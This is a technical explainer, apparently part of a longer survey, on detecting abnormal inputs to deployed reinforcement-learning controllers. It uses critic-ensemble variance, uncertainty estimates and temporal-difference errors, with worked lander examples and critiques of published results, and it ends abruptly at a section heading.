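# Detecting abnormal inputs to deployed learned controllers from value estimates, uncertainty and density models

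## Learned controllers, abnormal inputs and the measures of a detector

A learned controller, or policy, is a trained function that repeatedly maps observations of a physical or simulated system to actions on it. Engineers often produce one by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts a neural network to increase later rewards. They can also train the network to copy recorded demonstrations. Such policies have controlled robot hands, racing drones and the magnets of a fusion reactor.

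A learned controller is trained under a limited range of conditions. Observations that those conditions produce are in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) points out that there is no agreed definition more precise than this. After deployment, a camera may get dirty or a motor may wear, and the controller keeps issuing actions as before. An anomaly detector is a second program that runs alongside the controller and raises an alarm in such cases, so that a person or a simpler backup controller can take over.

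### The control loop

A simulated moon lander from Gymnasium, a software library of standard reinforcement-learning tasks, shows the parts of the loop. Gymnasium's documentation page *Lunar Lander* lists the rules. At each step the controller receives eight numbers: horizontal and vertical position and velocity, tilt angle, rate of rotation, and two flags for whether each leg touches the ground. It returns one of four actions: do nothing, or fire the left, main or right engine. The simulator then computes the next state and a reward. The reward rises as the lander slows and nears the pad, falls with tilt, and drops by 0.3 for every frame of main-engine fire. A safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100. One flight is an episode, and an episode that scores at least 200 points counts as a solution.

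Researchers describe such a loop as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′ given the present state s and action a. "Markov" means that nothing earlier matters: the next state depends only on s and a. The value function of a policy π is the total reward it can expect from a state, with later rewards discounted:

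Vπ(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting in s and acting by π,

where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. The Q-value Qπ(s, a) is the same expectation when the first action is a and π chooses all the later ones. The network that estimates either quantity is the critic.

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) trained a lander controller that uses one network as both critic and policy. The network outputs a Q-value for each of four actions, and the controller takes the action with the largest. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. After 210,000 practice steps, the controller averaged roughly 230 points over 30 flights.

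### Why no warning comes

This network computes four Q-values from any eight numbers, so the controller always has a largest value to pick and an action to take. The network has no output for "outside the training range", and training shaped its Q-values only around the states that the lander actually reached.

A network extrapolates when its input is unlike its training data. Sinha and colleagues note that image classifiers are often confidently wrong on such inputs. But Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a regular pattern across eight datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, network outputs often drifted towards a constant close to the best guess one could make without looking at the input. They studied supervised prediction, not critics. If critics behave the same way, this regularity would be of little help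 in detecting abnormal inputs, because a value estimate near the training average looks like one from normal flight.

A fault can also lower a controller's performance without causing an immediate failure. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) introduced faults into lander flights, choosing ones that would not cause a crash soon afterwards. The average score still fell from 213.5 points to 185.8 with random sensor noise, to 124.4 with a sensor reading stuck at zero, and to 81.0 with altered engine power.

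A purpose-built detector can also fail to warn. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a report by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, concerns the component of Tesla's camera-based driver-assistance system that should detect when glare or airborne obscurants degrade the cameras. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system missed the conditions that impaired its view, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla judged that an updated version might have affected three of the nine incidents. The nine incidents cannot be used to calculate a miss rate, because such a file leaves out drives on which a warning came in time. NHTSA was still requesting data in July 2026 (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

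### Inputs that depend on earlier actions

A controller's actions affect its later inputs, which violates the assumption, made in much of statistics, that test inputs are independent draws from one distribution. If the lander fires its left engine, for example, its next tilt and velocity depend on that choice. Mittag and colleagues give this dependence as a reason why methods built for image classifiers do not carry over directly to controllers.

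Errors can therefore compound. A slightly wrong action leads to a less familiar state, where the next action is worse. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) presents a failure detector for robots that builds on this. The detector computes a novelty score over a sliding window of recent observations, on the reasoning that a policy cannot recover from a run of unfamiliar ones.

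The loop also limits how researchers can test a detector. To study a stuck engine, they have to fly the lander with the fault in place, because the fault changes the lander's path and editing the actions in a stored flight would not. Mittag and colleagues run their engine and dynamics faults live for this reason, but they apply sensor faults to stored recordings, so the policy never reacts to the corrupted readings. Danesh and Fern feed corrupted readings to the policy, which is closer to deployment, where a false tilt reading can make the policy fire the wrong engine.

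### Sensory and semantic anomalies

Suppose the lander's altitude reading sticks at zero while the craft responds to its engines as before. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) call this a sensory anomaly because it changes what the controller observes but not the dynamics P(s′ | s, a). If the main engine loses power while every reading stays accurate, the anomaly is semantic because the dynamics have changed.

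Their test environments make the contrast exact by adding the same noise vector n at different points. In the sensory case, the simulator computes the true next state s′ and then gives the controller the observation o = s′ + n. In the semantic case, it adds n to the current state s before the transition, so the next state is drawn from P(· | s + n, a) and the craft's actual motion changes.

A sensory anomaly can still ruin the flight, since the controller acts on the false reading. It can also hide part of the state, so that the current observation no longer contains everything needed to choose well and the task becomes a partially observable Markov decision process. Both kinds of anomaly can occur at once. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car in a hailstorm, where ice disturbs the camera images and makes the road slippery. A detector cannot always distinguish the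 two kinds, because a velocity sensor that reads low and an engine that delivers too little thrust may both, for a while, produce a speed reading below the predicted one.

Readers who come from image recognition may misread the term "semantic shift". In that field it means new classes, such as an airplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use it that way in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Danesh and Fern's older terms, "sensor-injected" and "dynamics-injected", are plainer names for nearly the same division that Nasvytis and colleagues make.

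### Fitted on normal data only

Designers cannot list every fault that a deployed controller will meet, and they seldom have recordings of the ones that matter, so they fit most detectors on normal data alone. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) uses "unsupervised" to mean that the monitor is fitted without examples of unsafe inputs and has to characterise normal data and reject the rest. Nasvytis and colleagues also use held-out normal episodes to set the alarm threshold.

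Some methods are hard to classify under this definition. *Failure Prediction at Runtime* needs only a few successful runs and no failures, but someone must have judged that those runs succeeded. Guérin and colleagues got better monitors by first discarding the training images that their network misclassified, which required the correct labels.

A designer can go further and add artificial noise or foreign data during training, teaching the model to be uncertain about such inputs. This technique is called outlier exposure. The detector has then seen examples of abnormality, though not of the real fault, and good results on the disturbances used in training may not carry over to others. In image recognition, Li and colleagues kept only the 32 feature directions that best revealed one foreign image collection. Detection of that collection improved, but detection of other collections got markedly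 worse. A detector fitted on labelled failures is supervised, and its error rates do not belong in a ranking of methods that had no such labels.

### Unfamiliar, changed or failing

An alarm might mean that the input is unfamiliar, that the system has changed, or that the task is about to fail. Researchers often treat these as one problem. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis on monitoring robots, notes that researchers usually frame unreliable behaviour as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

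In the lander task, unfamiliar readings, a change in the system and a crash can easily occur separately. A hard initial push can send an undamaged craft to a part of the sky it rarely reached in training, and it may still land safely. If the readings start to arrive ten steps late, the system has changed, even though each reading on its own is one that normal flights produce. A controller that averages 230 points may also crash occasionally from an ordinary start with no fault present.

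Guérin and colleagues formally distinguish novelty from error. For a model f and a function Ω that gives the true answer, the model's scope is the set of inputs x with f(x) = Ω(x), and they want a monitor to reject exactly the inputs outside it. Their example is an image classifier that is right on 93.7% of its test pictures. Brightening the pictures by a factor of two lowers this to 80.4%, by three to 55.2%, and by four to 37.9%. A monitor that rejected every picture brightened by a factor of two could count as detecting novelty, but it would also reject the 80.4% that the model classifies correctly. Errors on familiar pictures are the more dangerous mismatch, because a perfect novelty detector accepts all of those pictures.

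Guérin and colleagues would have detectors target errors instead of novelty. Li and colleagues also see a misalignment, but they keep novelty as the target and object to using a classifier to detect it, since a classifier has no reason to learn features it does not need to tell its own classes apart. They trained one on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A distance score in its feature space separated the dogs from the familiar classes barely better than chance.

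Scope is harder to define for a controller than for a classifier. Several actions may be acceptable in the same state, and the effect of a bad one may appear only a hundred steps later, so failure is mostly a property of whole episodes.

Aviation adds a written specification of the operating conditions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. It distinguishes monitors for the operating conditions the designers specified, the training distribution and the model's scope. The specification alone is not enough, because a landing approach in permitted weather can still look unlike any training image. None of the three monitors tests for changed dynamics, which a controller needs, though a component that only reads images hardly does.

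### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the system that more data would not remove. The lander has an optional wind setting that draws a random offset for each episode, so even a perfect model could not predict the gusts at the start of a new flight. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. If no practice flight ever descended upside down, the records do not determine the Q-value for that situation, and recording such flights would provide the missing data.

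Detectors mostly need to measure epistemic uncertainty, because one that responds to all uncertainty alike will raise alarms in ordinary gusty weather. Danesh and Fern treat the two kinds separately. Their prediction model outputs a spread of possible next observations to capture randomness, and they train an ensemble of five such models from different starting conditions. Disagreement among the models can indicate missing data, but they did not check how well the ensemble captures epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty also doesn't prove that conditions have changed. As Sinha and colleagues observe, a model may do badly on rare inputs even when test and training conditions are identical.

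### Scores, alarms and error rates

At each step t a detector computes an anomaly score z, higher when it finds more evidence of abnormality. The simplest rule raises an alarm when z exceeds a threshold, which designers usually choose from scores on normal data. Two error rates follow. Take an invented batch of 1,000 lander flights, 20 of them with a fault:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
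| Faulty flights | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Normal flights | 49 | 931 | 980 |

Per episode, the false-alarm rate is 49/980, or 5%, and the miss rate is 2/20, or 10%. Even at these rates, only 18 of the 67 alarms, about 27%, were for real faults, and that share falls further as faults become rarer.

False alarm rates can be compared directly only if they use the same unit. Nasvytis and colleagues aim for false alarms in 1% of normal episodes. Danesh and Fern count the share of normal time points with an alarm, and on the lander they measured 7% to 14%. If steps were independent, a rate of 1% per step would produce at least one false alarm in 99% of 500-step flights. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring scores are similar, so false alarms cluster, but converting one rate into the other requires the score sequences.

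Miss rates per step can also be misleading. In one of the faults that Mittag and colleagues simulate, the dynamics change only on steps where the main engine fires, but every step after the onset is labelled "abnormal". A detector that reacted only to the altered steps would be counted as missing the rest.

Detection delay is the number of steps from the start of an anomaly to the first alarm. When no alarm comes, Mittag and colleagues record the time left in the episode as the delay, which is 334 steps in their set-up, so the average delay combines late alarms with missed anomalies. A detector that always raises an alarm has a delay of zero, so delay means little without the false-alarm rate.

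The remaining measures do not use a fixed threshold. AUROC is the probability that a random abnormal score exceeds a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose the normal scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and the abnormal scores are 0.35, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The abnormal score is higher in 16 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.80. The FPR at 95% TPR is the share of normal scores that would raise an alarm if the threshold were set to catch 95% of the abnormal ones. With only four abnormal scores, the threshold must catch them all, so it must be just below 0.35. Two of the five normal scores are above it, which gives an FPR of 40%. An uninformative detector would have an FPR of about 95%. Setting this threshold requires abnormal scores, so the measure can be used to compare detectors in a benchmark but not to configure one for deployment.

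AUROC figures also depend on how the researchers computed them. Scores may drift upwards during a normal flight, so careful comparisons match normal and abnormal scores by time step. Nasvytis and colleagues report the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so their figures cannot fall below 0.5. A detector that ranks normal steps above abnormal ones can therefore look useful, even though an alarm set for high scores would miss the anomaly.

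## Disagreement among value estimates

Several critics trained for the same task can be used to detect unfamiliar states, which a single critic's estimate does not reveal. The critics' estimates are usually close on states that resemble the training data and may diverge elsewhere, so a detector can use their spread as its anomaly score. This can add little computation, because many reinforcement-learning algorithms already train two critics.

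### From several critics to one score

At each step, the detector passes the current state s and the chosen action a to N critics. It averages their Q-values, then averages the squared distances from that mean:

Q̄(s, a) = (1/N) Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

z(s, a) = (1/N) Σᵢ [Qᵢ(s, a) − Q̄(s, a)]²

Suppose the moon lander has five critics. On a familiar approach to the pad, they estimate the value at 41, 42, 40, 43 and 42. The mean is 41.6, the squared distances from it add up to 5.2, and the variance is 5.2/5 = 1.04. In an upside-down descent, which never occurred in training, they give 20, 65, 38, 51 and 12. The mean is 37.2, so a detector that tracked only the mean would barely react. But the variance is 379, and any threshold between 1.04 and 379 separates the two states.

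The score is in squared reward units. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, the variance grows a hundredfold, so a threshold chosen for one task can't be reused for another. Some detectors take the square root of the variance, which gives 1.02 and 19.5 here and ranks states in the same order.

### Why the spread shrinks near the data

A simple linear critic, Q = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, shows the mechanism. Here x₁ is the lander's height and x₂ is its tilt, and the lander never tilted in training. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the prediction error times that weight's input. The input to w₂ was always zero, so w₂ keeps its random starting value in every critic, while w₁ converges to nearly the same value in all of them. The critics therefore give nearly the same estimate for any upright lander. At a tilt of x₂, the variance of their estimates is about x₂² times the variance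 of the starting values of w₂.

Most weights in a neural network respond to many inputs, so familiar and unfamiliar states don't separate this cleanly. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) relies on an older result that, in regression models, epistemic uncertainty is roughly inversely proportional to the density of training data around an input.

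In the tilt example, this method would fail if all five critics started with w₂ close to zero, or if training included a penalty that shrinks idle weights, because the critics would then agree at every tilt. Neural network critics may fail in a similar way. If they drift as Kang and colleagues found supervised networks do, all five could approach the same constant, and the variance would vanish.

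Critics can also disagree widely about familiar states. A critic learns from the target r + γQ(s′, a′), which contains its own estimate for the next state, so a poor estimate of a rare state can spread back to the common states that lead to it. Random variation in returns also causes disagreement. If the returns from one state have a standard deviation of 50 and each critic has averaged 25 separate outcomes, the variance across their estimates will be about 50²/25 = 100. More flights would reduce this variance, but it takes far more of them to reach the same level in a gusty region than in a calm one.

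### Cheaper substitutes for separate networks

Training N complete networks takes N times as much computation as training one. Bootstrap heads reduce the computation by using a single network whose hidden layers are shared by N separate outputs, each of which serves as a critic. Sedlmeier and colleagues used two hidden layers of 64 units and ten heads. For every recorded step, their program draws a mask of ten random bits, and a head is trained on that step only if its bit is 1. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.7, each head is trained on a different subset of about 70% of the data. If the probability is 1, all heads are trained on the same data and differ only in their starting weights.

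If the shared layers map an abnormal input to the same activations as a normal one, all ten heads return their normal outputs, so their variance does not change and the input goes undetected.

A random prior network has random weights that training never changes, and its output is added to the output of the heads. If each head has a different prior, it must learn to cancel that prior wherever there is data. Elsewhere the priors remain in the sums and keep the heads' estimates different. In the tilt example, this amounts to giving each critic a fixed random multiple of x₂ that no weight penalty can remove.

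Monte Carlo dropout needs only one critic. Ordinary dropout switches off random units during training so that the network does not depend on any one of them. Monte Carlo dropout also does this after training, running the same input through the network T times with different units off and treating the T outputs as if they came from T critics. Monte Carlo DropConnect sets random weights to zero instead. Both methods produce some spread on every input by design. The spread indicates a lack of training data only if training has made the output less sensitive to the dropped units or weights on familiar inputs.

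Dropout did not reliably meet that condition in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019), which tracked the uncertainty of several critics over 10,000 training episodes. The agent learned to walk from the left half of a small grid to a goal in the right half, and was tested with the two sides swapped. With bootstrap heads, uncertainty fell during training and was higher on the swapped grid throughout. With dropout, it sometimes rose during training and could end up higher on the familiar grid. A variant that learns its own dropout rate for each layer did not fix the problem. These curves are averages over whole episodes and 30 runs, so we can infer little from them about how well a single step's score would separate the two grids.

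### Critics that agree and are wrong

Suppose the lander's main engine is about to cut out near the ground, but the readings are still normal. The five critics' estimates are 58, 59, 58, 60 and 59, although the true expected reward is −80. The variance of these estimates is 0.56, lower than on the familiar approach.

An identity shows what the detector misses. If Q* is the true value, then

average of (Qᵢ − Q*)² = variance + (Q̄ − Q*)².

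Here the left side is 19,266. The variance contributes only 0.56, and the rest is the squared error of the mean, which the detector cannot measure. Critics that share their training data, architecture and reward function can easily share a mistake. Critics can also disagree when their mean is accurate. If the true value of the upside-down descent were 37, the mean of 37.2 would be almost exact, but the variance of 379 would still raise an alarm.

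### Early tests with new goals

In 2020 Sedlmeier and colleagues built these scores into a detector, UBOOD (uncertainty-based out-of-distribution classification). It raises an alarm when the variance for the chosen action is more than one standard deviation above the mean training score. If the scores were normally distributed, about 16% of familiar steps would exceed this limit.

They tested it on two tasks with deterministic dynamics. One was a 12 by 4 grid, where the agent loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. In training, the agent starts in one of the five leftmost columns and the goal lies in one of the five rightmost. Each altered version shifts the starting columns one further right and the goal columns one further left. The other task used a lander whose pad moves step by step from the upper left of the scene to the lower right.

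They report F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of unfamiliar samples that raised an alarm):

| Source of the critics' spread | Grid, F1 | Lander, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap heads, with or without priors | 0.674 to 0.958 | up to 0.903 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.020 to 0.738 | 0.280 to 0.484 |

The score of 0.674 comes from the mildest change to the grid and is poor, since a detector that raised an alarm at every step would score 0.667 with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar samples. The low score is partly due to the labels. If starts and goals are uniformly random within their ranges, 64% of the layouts in that version could also have occurred in training, yet all of them are labeled unfamiliar. Only in the fifth version do the ranges no longer overlap with those used in training, and there the heads scored 0.958.

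The lander result comes from an easy detection problem. The controller receives the pad's coordinates as input, and in the most altered version the pad's horizontal position is outside the training range from the first step. A worn engine would be harder to detect because it doesn't put any input outside that range at the start.

Sedlmeier and colleagues also compared uncertainty with the reward the agent earned. With bootstrap heads, uncertainty rose across the altered grids as reward fell. With dropout, uncertainty fell sharply between the second and third versions, even though reward also fell.

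### Altered physics

In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) compared ensembles, dropout and DropConnect, and concluded that ensembles did best overall. They tested the methods by changing the physics of two standard tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum, and by corrupting the images that a controller receives in the video game Pong.

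The highest reported AUROC is 0.993, for an ensemble on a cart whose pole is four times the normal length. The ensemble's other four trials gave 0.826 to 0.870, and the mean of all five was 0.883. DropConnect's mean on the same pole was about the same, at 0.880, but its results varied more between trials.

On the pendulum, the ensemble averaged about 0.60 when the pole was a tenth of its normal length and 0.573 when it was a twentieth of its normal mass, not far above chance. Dropout scored somewhat higher, from 0.614 to 0.684, but on different alterations. The pendulum controller was also trained with a different algorithm, which may explain part of the gap between the tasks.

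In Pong, the ensemble was clearly ahead on blurred and pixelated images and about level with DropConnect on noisy ones. Its best score was 0.910 on moderate motion blur, but it scored 0.841 on the heaviest blur, so a more damaged input does not always produce more disagreement.

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro tested only the altered versions on which the trained controller failed, so their figures don't measure how often disagreement also rises after a change that the controller handles well. A user who wants warnings of failure would count an alarm after such a change as false.

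### Ensembles that spoil the controller

Extra critics can interfere with learning. *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Bykovets, Metz and colleagues, 2022) adds uncertainty estimates to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that trains a policy and a critic together on the current policy's recent experience. In the paper, value uncertainty is the standard deviation of several critics' estimates. Policy uncertainty is the standard deviation of several policy networks' outputs, averaged over the possible actions or the components of an action.

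Networks trained with PPO may forget states from early training that the improved policy no longer visits, so those states can be out-of-distribution by the end of training. Bykovets and colleagues therefore collected familiar states by running the finished policy. To collect unfamiliar ones, they altered gravity, friction or body dimensions in simulated robots and ran the policy for 100 steps in each of 50 altered versions.

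They compared four separate networks with Masksembles, a method that resembles dropout but uses a few fixed masks whose overlap the designer chooses. The AUROC figures are for value uncertainty:

| Simulated robot | Ensemble: AUROC | Ensemble: reward | Masksembles: AUROC | Masksembles: reward | Plain PPO: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.74 | 713 | 0.76 | 2,674 | 3,057 |
| Ant | 0.17 | 989 | 0.82 | 4,885 | 5,190 |
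| Walker2d | 0.97 | 129 | 0.76 | 2,328 | 2,959 |
| Swimmer | 0.93 | 26 | 0.88 | 151 | 179 |

An AUROC of 0.17 means that in 83% of pairs of familiar and unfamiliar states, the familiar state had the higher uncertainty, so an alarm triggered by high uncertainty would go off mainly in normal operation. Nasvytis and colleagues would report the same result as 0.83 under their convention. The 0.97 on Walker2d is no better as evidence. Bykovets and colleagues attribute it to a collapsed policy that hardly moved, which made the normal data so uniform that almost anything else stood out.

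The ensemble controllers earned only 4% to 23% of plain PPO's reward, so these scores come from controllers too weak to deploy. Bykovets and colleagues suspect that sharing data hurt performance, because each network learned partly from the other policies' experience, while PPO requires experience from the policy being trained. They note that ensembles have done better with algorithms that can learn from older data.

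Value uncertainty also rose when the Ant was off the ground, where its choice of action makes little difference to the reward. This happens at the start of normal episodes, when the simulator drops the Ant into the scene, so a fixed threshold could produce a false alarm at the same point in every run.

The entropy of a policy's action probabilities is also a poor detector of abnormal inputs. In four Atari games, it gave AUROCs of only 0.45 to 0.53. Entropy can be high even in a familiar state if two equally good actions split the probability between them.

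### Critics trained on altered simulators

In all these methods, disagreement is a by-product of random weights, masks or missing data. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) adds a loss meant to produce disagreement. Its method, UARL (uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning), builds on domain randomization, in which engineers vary a simulator's parameters, such as mass and friction, during training so that the policy can cope with a real robot whose parameters they don't know exactly.

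They record two datasets with the same policy. The nominal data come from the current range of parameters, and the "repulsive" data come from a somewhat wider range. For critic i, let the target be yᵢ = r + γQᵢ(s′, a′). The critic then minimises

average over nominal data of (Qᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ · average over repulsive data of exp(−(Qᵢ − yᵢ)² / 2δ²).

The squared-error term is the usual loss for training a critic. The exponential term penalises the critic for being accurate on the repulsive data. It equals 1 when the critic matches its target and falls towards 0 as the two move apart. Danesh and colleagues set δ to 0.01, so a gap of 0.01 lowers the penalty to 0.61 and a gap of 0.03 lowers it to 0.01. They adjust λ to keep the exponential term at about 10% of the total loss.

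The penalty pushes each critic away from its own target, but not away from the other critics. If two critics both have a target of 40 and both return 41, neither incurs a penalty, even though their variance is zero. Different starting weights may well send the critics in different directions, and the published plots suggest that they often do.

UARL is a form of outlier exposure because it uses repulsive data, and most of its tests change the same parameter as that data, but by more. In one test, the friction coefficient is 0.8, compared with 0.5 in the nominal data and 0.6 in the repulsive data. This test does not measure how UARL responds to a stuck joint.

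### How UARL compared with other critic ensembles

Danesh and colleagues compared UARL with four other methods on a simulated Ant with altered body mass, before and after rounds of fine-tuning on a wider range of masses. The variances for familiar and unfamiliar masses overlapped with PBRL and RORL, which use critic ensembles to make policies more robust. EDAC, which trains ten critics to have different gradients, separated the variances well after one round of fine-tuning but rarely after two. DARL, which bases its uncertainty on distances, separated them well only before fine-tuning. UARL separated them at every stage. The evidence consists of plots of 100 runs each, without false-alarm or miss rates.

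A further test, in which the friction jumped from 0.5 to 0.8 partway through a HalfCheetah run, was less fair. UARL's variance rose above its limit, while the critics of three other methods (H2O, VGDF and RLPD) gave no clear signal. But those three, unlike UARL, had trained on recordings made at a friction of 0.8, so the lack of an alarm was arguably correct.

UARL usually runs with two critics, so its score is a quarter of the squared difference between their estimates. Using only two takes little compute but makes the score erratic. Of the five values for the upside-down lander, 20 and 12 give a variance of 16, while 65 and 12 give 702.

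Independent figures on disagreement among value estimates would help. The 2026 lander benchmark of Mittag and colleagues does not provide them because none of its eight detectors uses critics. Its ensemble compares predictions of the next state.

### The gap between two true value functions

Danesh and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why the variance should rise. Let φ stand for the simulator's physical parameters and φ′ for those of the real robot. Their central proposition puts a lower limit on the largest difference between the true value functions of one policy under the two sets of parameters:

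max |Qφ′ − Qφ| ≥ [γ(L_R + L_T · Lip(Qφ′)) / (1 + γ)] · ‖φ′ − φ‖.

The constants L_R and L_T limit how fast rewards and transitions can change, and Lip(Qφ′) is the steepest slope of the value function. The paper concludes that any change in the parameters forces a proportional change in the true values, and that the ensemble's variance will reliably detect it.

The proof relies on a lemma that gives an upper bound on how much a parameter change can alter a critic's training target, but it wrongly uses that bound as a lower bound. For a counterexample, suppose φ affects only how a loose cable swings, and the cable never influences the reward or the robot's motion. The true values are then identical under φ and φ′, so the left side is zero, but the right side is positive as long as the reward depends on something, such as speed.

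Even a correct proof would not be enough, because the proposition compares true value functions, while the detector compares the outputs of trained critics with fixed weights. Those outputs depend only on s and a, so a change in dynamics can affect the critics' disagreement only by leading to unfamiliar states or actions. If the lander's main engine loses half its power, the five critics still return 41, 42, 40, 43 and 42 for the same state and action, and the variance is still 1.04. The variance can rise only after the weak engine has brought the craft into states that training covered poorly, such as a much faster descent. If the craft stays within familiar states, the detector will miss the fault.

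Danesh and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that low variance among the critics' value estimates does not prove that the conditions are familiar, since the estimates may match by coincidence. They add that variance alone does not distinguish a shift in conditions from ordinary randomness.

### The deployment gate and the ANYmal trial

UARL mainly uses the score to decide whether a policy is ready for a real robot. Engineers first record a few runs on the robot with an older, safe policy, then compute the critics' variance on those recordings. If the variance is above a threshold, they widen the simulator's parameter range, fine-tune the policy and the critics, and check again.

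The paper describes that threshold inconsistently. The text sets it at the 5th percentile of the variances from 100 familiar runs and treats anything higher as out-of-distribution, which would reject about 95% of familiar data. The figures instead show a 95% limit, which is presumably the intended rule. An appendix gives another formula, which adds a multiple of σ/√N to σ², where σ² is the variance on familiar data and N is the number of critics. Because σ/√N is in reward units and σ² is in squared reward units, rescaling the rewards would change the false-alarm rate.

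Danesh and colleagues support the gate with results from three rounds of fine-tuning on the simulated Ant, in which variance on the target data fell while reward in the target conditions rose. Both would be expected to improve as the training range approaches the target, so the pattern does not establish that variance can identify the unsafe policy among several with similar training.

The hardware trial used ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot with 12 driven joints. Danesh and colleagues trained its policy with PPO and two critics in 4,096 parallel simulations, and recorded ten runs of a safe default policy on the real robot. With a simulated payload between −1 and +1 kg, the variance on those runs exceeded the threshold, and the gate rejected the policy. They widened the range to −3 to +3 kg, fine-tuned for 1,000 steps and recalculated the threshold, and the variance on all the recorded runs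 fell below it. They treated ground friction the same way, then let the robot walk for 60 seconds at a time on concrete, carpet and coated terrazzo, and with a 3 kg payload. It completed every run without a fall, an overheated motor or excess current.

The trial shows that a policy the gate accepted could walk. Danesh and colleagues report no run of the rejected policy, which might have walked just as well, so the trial doesn't show that the gate prevented an accident. The 3 kg payload was at the edge of the new training range, so the trial didn't test unfamiliar conditions either. The recordings came from the default policy, and the new policy may reach states that the default policy never visits.

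The results for detection during operation are from simulation. On the ANYmal robot, UARL's variance separated unfamiliar payloads and slippery floors from familiar conditions, while plain PPO's curves for familiar and unfamiliar conditions overlapped heavily.

### Rejecting impossible proposals

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes a critic ensemble that checks a plan before the robot acts. A language model proposes skills for a robot arm, such as picking up a box, and a Q-function estimates each skill's chance of success. The language model sometimes proposes an impossible skill, such as picking up the table. Such skills did not appear in training, and the Q-function wrongly gave some of them high values. The planner then selected the impossible skill, and the attempt ended in a control error or another failure.

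*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* trains eight Q-functions per skill and rejects a proposal when the variance of their values reaches a threshold. The threshold is 0.10 for picking and pulling, 0.12 for placing and 0.06 for pushing. The Q-values are probabilities, so their variance cannot exceed 0.25. If seven Q-functions return 1 and one returns 0, the variance is 0.109, which is enough to reject a pick but not a placement. If all eight return 1 for an impossible pick, the variance is 0 and the check accepts the pick.

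The critics' task here is simpler than a lander critic's because each skill is a single decision that succeeds or fails. The Q-functions therefore learn from observed outcomes, never from their own estimates of a later state. The thesis sets the thresholds by comparing normal data with 100,000 invalid examples for each skill. The variance was about ten times as large on the invalid examples. Because these examples are labelled abnormalities, the check is partly supervised. They were easy to produce because the designers knew in advance which requests were impossible.

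## Value estimates checked against observed rewards and progress

Disagreement among critics depends only on the current state and action, so a weak engine goes undetected until the lander reaches an unfamiliar state. A detector can react sooner if it waits one step and compares the critic's estimate with the observed reward and the estimate for the new state.

### The temporal-difference error

Splitting off the first reward in the definition of the value function gives the Bellman equation, V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]. The temporal-difference (TD) error is the gap between its two sides on one observed step:

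δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Suppose the critic estimates a state's value at 10, the next reward is 1 and the discount is 0.9. If the next state's estimated value is also 10, the error is 1 + 9 − 10 = 0, and the step went as predicted. If the next state's estimated value is 4, the error is 1 + 3.6 − 10 = −5.4, so the step turned out worse than predicted.

Under training conditions, an exact critic's errors average zero in every state, although single errors still vary with gusts and other randomness. If a fault changes the dynamics from P to P′ and leaves the immediate reward alone, the average error becomes

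E[δ] = γ (E_P′[V(s′)] − E_P[V(s′)]).

The fault is therefore detectable only to the extent that it changes the average value of the next state. An engine at half power leaves the lander falling faster, which lowers the next state's value at the first weak burn. A fault that pushes the lander left instead of right does not change the average if both positions are equally good, though a model that predicts all eight readings could detect it.

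Errors on successive steps also add up in a useful way, because the intermediate values cancel:

Σ γᵗδₜ = Σ γᵗrₜ + γᵀV(s_T) − V(s₀).

The sum of the errors at each step compares the value estimated at the start with the rewards collected since then plus the current estimate of future rewards. Small errors in the same direction add up, so the sum can reveal a slow fault that no single step would.

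The TD error also has an older definition, the difference between successive predictions. Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, show that the two definitions can give different values in deep networks, increasingly so as the networks become more nonlinear. A designer should at least use the same formula in calibration and deployment.

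### Faults that leave the error near zero

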